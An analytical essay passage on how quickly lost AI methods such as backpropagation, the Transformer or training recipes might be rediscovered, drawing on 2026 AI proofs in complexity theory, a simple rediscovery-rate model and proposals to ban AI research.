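The strongest AI systems have gone far beyond Strassen's method. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the recent history. In August 2026 Google DeepMind lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. With the October method, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 7 for Strassen's. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent. The blogger had expected either a better method or a long wait, and had never considered that someone might prove the exponent could go no lower.

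The contrast with the small unlearned models is striking, but capability isn't the only difference. OpenAI's system could draw on more than fifty years of work that followed Strassen's, whereas Zhao and colleagues had tried to remove Strassen's own idea from their models. Frontier systems can also search for much longer. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI model used about 10,000 agents at once to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. The work cost millions of dollars and took about 88 hours, which is equivalent to about 100 years of work by a single agent.

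Even these systems usually fail on open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics, including theoretical computer science. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that these were under 10% of the problems the AI had attempted, which implies that it attempted more than 3,700. Some of those problems may have no solution within reach. The problem behind a lost method should be easier on average, because people have solved it at least once.

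### How independent were the twin proofs?

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI published on November 23, 2026 look like a simultaneous discovery by machines. The theorem is about two ways of turning a table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both add up many products of this kind, but in the determinant some have minus signs, which cancel most of the work and make it quick to compute. VP ≠ VNP means that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

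More precisely, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size *n*. Anthropic proved that it is at least

2^(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. Since *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* · log *n*) with logarithms to base 2, this is the same as *n* raised to the power *c* · (log *n*)^(1/3), which keeps growing as *n* does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. That is a slightly weaker result, but enough to prove the theorem.

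Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs used similar techniques. Both compress a computation and end with diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, even though mathematicians had developed a research program for applying it to such questions. OpenAI's proof doesn't follow that program either.

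Two independent systems could have taken the same unusual route because it was the easiest. Similar training could also have led them there, since both companies' models learn from much of the same published mathematics. The complete argument was probably not in that material. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom Zhang quotes, said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had.

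OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic's paper in the four hours between the two releases. OpenAI's bound is weaker, which it would have had little reason to publish if it had copied the paper, and the proofs differ at key steps. It would also have had to write a new paper and a computer-checked version within those hours. The short gap is weak evidence of when each system found its proof, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as a rival publishes.

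An earlier leak is harder to rule out. The Czech news item *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, by miho, describes the proofs as independent, but neither company's account of what its staff knew is public. A rumor that the other company had succeeded would have been only a small hint, since most experts already believed that the theorem was true. The two proofs are probably independent derivations from a largely shared body of knowledge.

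A similar pair from October is weaker evidence. The exponential-time hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own paper later the same week. Researchers had built many other results on the hypothesis, so the news that it was false was a valuable hint. Anthropic may already have had its proof, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. Two mathematicians posted simpler versions within days, which shows how quickly others could follow once they had the result.

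Independence is even harder to judge when different people use the same model. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes a case from July 2026 in which an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers used the same OpenAI model in different ways. Even if the two teams never communicated, the model was a common source. If the central idea came from the model both times, it makes more sense to count one discovery than two independent ones.

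### A fair test for backpropagation

None of these experiments shows how readily a capable machine would rediscover backpropagation. In a fair test, developers would train a model close to the current frontier from scratch on text that doesn't contain the method. They would have to remove the adjoint method, reverse-mode differentiation and every other version of backpropagation, along with software that contains it. They would keep the chain rule, gradient descent and smooth units, because people would still have these if they lost backpropagation. They should also train a second model with the same amount of unrelated material removed, to check whether the filtering had damaged the first.

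Indirect clues would be harder to filter out. Any article about a network with billions of weights implies that somebody can train it at a reasonable cost. It would therefore make sense to train two versions, one with such articles, which matches the case of a suppressed method that people know is possible, and one without them, which is closer to the case of a forgotten method that nobody knows to look for.

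Researchers would then give each model a network, some data and a limited amount of computation, and ask it to make the error as small as possible. They should not tell the model that an efficient way to compute all the slopes exists, because that hint helped Griewank. A separate set of trials could include the hint to measure how much difference it makes.

The researchers should accept any method that does what backpropagation does with similar resources. They could check this by counting operations as the network grows, because nudging one weight at a time soon requires far more operations than backpropagation. The networks should also have many layers, to exclude solutions like AutoML-Zero's that work only for two.

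One success would be enough to bring a lost method back, so the test should include thousands of long attempts. The researchers should report how many attempts succeeded and how much computation they used. Attempts by a single model may all miss the same ideas, so it would be better to use several models trained in different ways.

Backpropagation might also be unusually easy to find, given how many people found it. The researchers would need to repeat the test with other methods, including some with only one known discoverer, such as batch normalization. These tests could measure how often a machine derives a method and makes it work, but not how long people would take to adopt it.

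## How long a lost AI method would stay lost today

Nobody has tested how long a lost AI method would stay lost today, so anyone estimating it has to combine historical evidence with guesses. They also have to specify what else has disappeared with the method and who may look for a replacement.

### Four kinds of loss

In the mildest case, only one method is lost. Suppose backpropagation vanished from every paper, program and memory, including whatever AI models had learned about it. Researchers would still have calculus, gradient descent, fast chips, large datasets and thousands of colleagues who work on neural networks. Existing networks would still work, because running them takes only the forward pass, and those with billions of weights would make it obvious that an efficient training method had once existed. People might not notice the loss of a less conspicuous method, such as a better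 way to filter training data.

A much larger loss would remove all deep learning literature, software and trained models, but leave the chips, calculus and optimization theory. Small tests would run quickly once somebody had written the software. But people would have to rediscover many ideas, some of them useless without the others, and few would have a reason to look. AI systems could not help, because they depend on the lost methods.

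A ban on publication would leave researchers with nearly everything they need to reinvent a method. They would know that it worked, as OpenAI's rivals did after o1, and they could look for it with current tools. But one group's success would not help the next, and nobody could combine partial results from several groups.

After a ban on research, people would still have the mathematics, ordinary computers and the knowledge that the method had worked, but the ban would remove most of the people trying to rediscover it, along with their funding and access to large computers.

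### A simple model

A rough model can combine these conditions:

λ = *N* · *p* · *t* · *k*.

Here λ is the average number of times per year that somebody finds the idea, *N* is the number of people seriously looking, and *p* is each person's chance of finding it in a year if tests are easy and nobody knows whether a solution exists. The factor *t* is 1 when tests are easy and closer to 0 when they are hard. The factor *k* is 1 when nobody knows that the method is possible and higher when people do. The rediscovery rate is 1 − *e*^(−λ), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

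All the inputs in the table are hypothetical values chosen to show how the factors combine. Every row uses a *p* of 1 in 2,000.

| Case | *N* | *t* | *k* | Rediscovery rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method missing, nobody knows it existed | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 39% | 2 years |
| All deep learning literature gone (for each idea) | 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 12% | 8 years |
| Publication banned: first group to find it | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 86% | 6 months |
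| Publication banned: one particular group of 50 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 10 years |
| Research banned | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4% | 250 years |

The two rows for a publication ban differ by a factor of 20 because somebody would find the method quickly, but a given company or country might wait a long time. The first figure is relevant to a government that wants to keep a method from everyone, and the second to a company that wants to stay ahead of one rival. Ten years is too long an estimate for a method like o1's, because most of its parts were already in print. Two companies matched it in about four months.

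The value of *k* is especially uncertain. In the unlearning experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that a general hint raised one model's success rate with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes, from zero to 84%, but did not help with Strassen's method. Even a general hint contains more information than the fact that a solution exists. More people also search for a method when they know it is possible, so in practice *k* and *N* rise together.

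### Many ideas and substitutes

A modern AI system depends on many ideas, not one. Suppose that ten are missing and that people find each at an average rate of 0.5 a year, so that each takes two years on average. If nobody can start on an idea until the previous one is in place, the waits add up to 20 years. If people can look for all ten at once, the wait ends when they find the last one. With ten ideas missing, finds arrive at a combined rate of five a year, so the first takes 0.2 years on average. The next takes 0.22 years, and so on up to two years for the last. The total is

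(1 / 0.5) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 5.9 years.

This saves time only if there are more searchers. If the same people split up among all ten ideas instead of working on one at a time, they find 0.5 ideas a year overall, so finding all ten still takes 20 years.

One hard idea can also add more to the wait than all the others combined. If ten ideas must be found one after another, and people find nine of them at a rate of one a year and the tenth at 0.05 a year, the expected wait is 9 + 20 = 29 years. Using the average of the ten rates would give only about 11 years.

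Substitutes shorten the wait. If any of three methods would fill each gap, and people find each method at a rate of 0.5 a year, they fill each gap at a rate of 1.5 a year. Filling ten gaps then takes 6.7 years in sequence or 2 years in parallel. But the substitutes have to be good enough. People could train a small network by nudging its weights one at a time, but this would be no use for a large one.

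If all deep learning literature were lost, rediscovering ten ideas in sequence would take 80 years at the table's rate of eight years per idea. That assumes a constant number of searchers, but early successes attract more people, as they did after 1986. If each find doubled the number of searchers until it reached 8,000, the ten ideas would take about 18 years. The first few ideas would take up most of that time, because few people would yet believe the subject was worth working on.

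### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is a short principle that anyone can check on a tiny network by nudging the weights one at a time.

The history of backpropagation suggests that the table's *p* is too low for it. Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun found it or a close relative within about three years in the early 1980s, when perhaps 200 people were interested in neural networks. That is about one find a year, or a yearly chance of 1 in 200 for each person. At that rate, 1,000 searchers with no other advantages would take about ten weeks on average. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because it leaves out the decades when people didn't find the method. But far more than 1,000 people would be looking today, so a wait of months seems more likely than one of many years.

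If only machine learning researchers lost backpropagation, they could recover it from control engineers or weather forecasters, who would still have the adjoint method.

### The Transformer and the cost of testing ideas

The Transformer is a particular combination of parts, so an exact rediscovery is less likely. But the job it does matters more than the exact design, and several designs might do that job. Showing that one of them worked would still take computing power, and researchers disagree about how much. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson writes that a crux in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

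The original experiments took little computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation behind 36 techniques used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations on eight chips. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second, so it could repeat them all in about 11 hours at full speed, or perhaps a day in practice.

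Barnett also found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing such techniques at scale can require many chips at once. But requirements have been rising. If the trends continue, by 2028 the median technique that needs substantial computation will take about 10^24 operations, 25,000 times as many as the Transformer did.

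These figures leave out failed experiments, which make up most of a search. If a team had to try 20 designs that each took as much computation as the Transformer to find one that worked, it would still need only about 20 days on one H100. The figures also leave out later tests to confirm that a technique helps in much larger models, and those tests can take far more computation. On the other hand, the original researchers may have used more computation than they needed.

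The counterargument is that small tests can be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading earlier networks for text, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. A modern Transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that even an early style of Transformer would need only about 1/350 as much.

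Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose benefits grow with scale could look modest in a small test, and some might even make small models worse. The warning is reasonable, but the Transformer is a weak example. Although some of its eightfold advantage came from later refinements, the original design would probably still have been noticeably better than an LSTM in a small test, so a researcher could have seen it was worth pursuing without knowing how valuable it would become.

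One example is the rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into model size. Two years later, a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because it tested small models, and the two rules gave similar results at that scale. By 2023, models were large enough that the older rule needed about 3.7 times as much computation to match the newer one. Someone who lost the newer rule and had only small computers might confidently rediscover the wrong one.

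Limited computing power would delay confirming that some ideas work more than it would delay deriving them. If the Transformer were lost, a few years seems a reasonable guess for how long it would take to find something that did the same job, provided many people were working on language models and had access to at least a few modern chips.

### A large training recipe

The recipe for a leading language model includes hundreds of choices about data, step sizes, the order of training and how to recover when a run goes wrong. If the recipe were lost, nobody would find exactly the same one again, but nobody would need it to build a comparable model.

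Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, including its methods for rescaling signals and tracking word order. Most made little difference, each saving less than a factor of two in computation. The separate gains, including the one from changing from LSTM to Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the measured total gain was only 7.9. The improvements partly overlap, so a team that missed some of them could recover part of the benefit from the others.

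The overlap also forces researchers to test choices together, which makes a recipe harder to recover piece by piece. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained using plain gradient descent with more than 128 examples per step. However, they cite another study that found only a very small gap between plain gradient descent and the usual method with the right settings. Someone who rediscovered a good method but used the wrong settings could easily conclude that it didn't work.

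It is unclear how many separate ideas a recipe contains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how one idea can look like many successive ones. If the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with computing power, each larger Transformer looks more efficient relative to an LSTM, even if nobody has invented anything new. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of such changes, and that most software progress may come from better data. If so, people would have fewer major ideas to recover, but would need large computers to see how much some of them helped.

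Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes to models with changes to training data between GPT-2 and recent open models. The comparison favored data, but they call it naive to conclude that most progress came from data engineering and that work on models mattered much less. Early open datasets contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to choose the text most likely to improve a model. The idea of selecting better text is easy to guess, but finding a good filter takes many experiments.

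Losing a recipe is therefore like losing many small ideas that people can look for in parallel, plus a few that they can confirm only with large training runs. A well-funded laboratory might match the lost recipe's results within a few years, especially if some of its staff still had the unwritten skills the work requires. A small group might never match them, because it could not afford the training runs.

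### Would the capability arrive anyway?

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture". It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. Neglecting a technology only delays the capability. Somebody may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

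The conjecture is about capabilities, so it would still be true if nobody ever rediscovered the Transformer, as long as another design did the same job. It also sets no deadline. At a constant rediscovery rate of 0.1% a year, somebody would almost certainly find an idea eventually, but the average wait would be 1,000 years. Bostrom accepts that history could have taken very different paths, and even that a rerun might have had no Industrial Revolution.

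He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability could be so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. This does not apply to a lost method, because the method had already worked. Or people could be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued. This could happen if interest in a problem faded. If the rediscovery rate started at 10% a year and halved every ten years, there would be about a 22% chance that nobody ever found the idea.

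Li and colleagues similarly argue that science would still have advanced if the world had adopted Church's account of computation instead of Turing's, or Franklin's work on DNA instead of Watson and Crick's. In their view, funding and infrastructure affect how and when breakthroughs happen, but not whether they do. However, both examples had a second discoverer close at hand, so they are less informative about ideas that had only one.

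The case for contingency rests on the low rate of duplication among ordinary papers, which Clancy puts at a few percent, and on path dependence, in which early choices make it more rewarding to continue in the same direction. The hardware lottery is one form of path dependence, and unequal effort is another. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took years to work out how best to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. With similar effort, LSTMs might have improved too. A comparison between a favored method and a neglected one therefore partly measures how much work each has received.

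Supporters of inevitability can reply that path dependence affects how much computation a capability requires more than whether anyone achieves it. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that, without Transformers, matching a 2023 model would have taken about 350 times as much computation. The computation used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so about four years of growth would have covered the difference.

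That is a short delay, but investors might not have paid for such growth if the results had been so much worse. Four years is therefore probably too low an estimate unless somebody had found a better substitute for the Transformer, in which case it is probably too high. The disagreement is partly about time. Substitutes and new tools make it plausible that most important AI capabilities are inevitable over a century, but contingency can make a large difference over the five or ten years that matter to a company or a government.

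### Proposals to restrict AI research

Some people want governments to stop researchers from finding better AI algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and have governments monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

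The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms and hardware make it easier over time to train a dangerous model, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in about four years. By their figures, 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in about a week.

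These proposals are meant to keep people from finding new ideas. They would not make people forget existing methods, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. Nobody would know in advance that the new ideas worked, so *k* is 1 in the model and the main aim is to reduce *N*.

Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because relatively few people do such research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of them critical to the leading models, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Each country would also need a secure way for people to report "inadvertent discoveries", which assumes that some people would find restricted ideas by accident.

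*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking privately about algorithms. But it estimates that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. If 99.9% of 70,000 researchers stopped, 70 would remain. With a *p* of 1 in 2,000 and a *t* of 0.2, the average wait for a new idea would be about 140 years, or about 14 years with the higher *p* suggested by backpropagation. The effect of a ban depends on how hard the next idea is to find, which nobody knows.

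Another weakness is that any one of several ideas might be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a new kind of AI without attracting attention. The book website's draft treaty, *Article VIII*, addresses this by restricting all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning and forbidding people to teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues' version would restrict other approaches only if they seemed likely to advance toward superintelligence. A broader ban covers more substitutes, but it also stops more harmless work and requires inspectors to watch more people.

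Critics also object that a long ban would require a global police state, because researchers would move to countries with weaker rules and better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models at home. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* attributes this concern to Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, and disputes it. The objection depends on algorithms continuing to improve during the ban. If a research ban worked well, algorithms would improve much more slowly, and there would be less need to monitor home computers. But if training dangerous models at home required only a few more discoveries, even slow progress could be enough to make it possible.

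Governments could instead control only the chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress, because some improvements work with little computation. Barnett's 2025 study supports this. Gundlach and colleagues view computing limits more favorably. If the largest gains appear only at scale, limits would make them harder to discover as well as to use. Both arguments can be right, because researchers under a strict limit could still find many useful ideas but would have trouble telling which ones would matter in a large model.

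### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could quickly add thousands of searchers. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that such systems would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. He also notes that a model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, so a small unmonitored cluster could be enough to run an AI system that does research.

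In the model, a research ban leaves ten people searching for the lost method, and they take an average of 250 years to find it. If a hidden project had AI systems equal to 1,000 human searchers, the average would fall to two and a half years. Keeping those systems from doing restricted research would matter far more than catching a few more people.

They would still need computers to test their ideas. Economists often describe such a limit with a formula that combines research labor *L* and computing power *C*, both set to 1 at today's level. With equal weights, the speed of progress is

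(½ · *L*^ρ + ½ · *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means that a shortage of one input limits the benefit of the other. If computing power stays fixed and AI provides unlimited labor, *L*^ρ falls to zero and the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, this limit is 2^5, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30. When ρ is −1, the limit is only 2. If rediscovery sped up in the same way, an average wait of two years would shrink to about three weeks at ρ = −0.2, but only to a year at ρ = −1. It is very hard to say which value is closer to the truth.

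Current evidence is also hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, lists many reports of AI contributing to optimization problems, including some in AI research, but notes that reports favor successes and that it is hard to judge how large the contributions are compared with human effort. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* says that it is still unclear how today's models affect the pace of AI progress, but that a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation of AI research.

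AI systems doing research would probably help most when a single well-defined method was missing, because they could test many candidates against a clear goal. They would help less if the method showed its value only in a very large training run. Copies of one model may also all miss the same idea, so a thousand copies would help less than a thousand independent people. If the method was still in their training data, the systems might be able to reproduce it without having to rediscover it.
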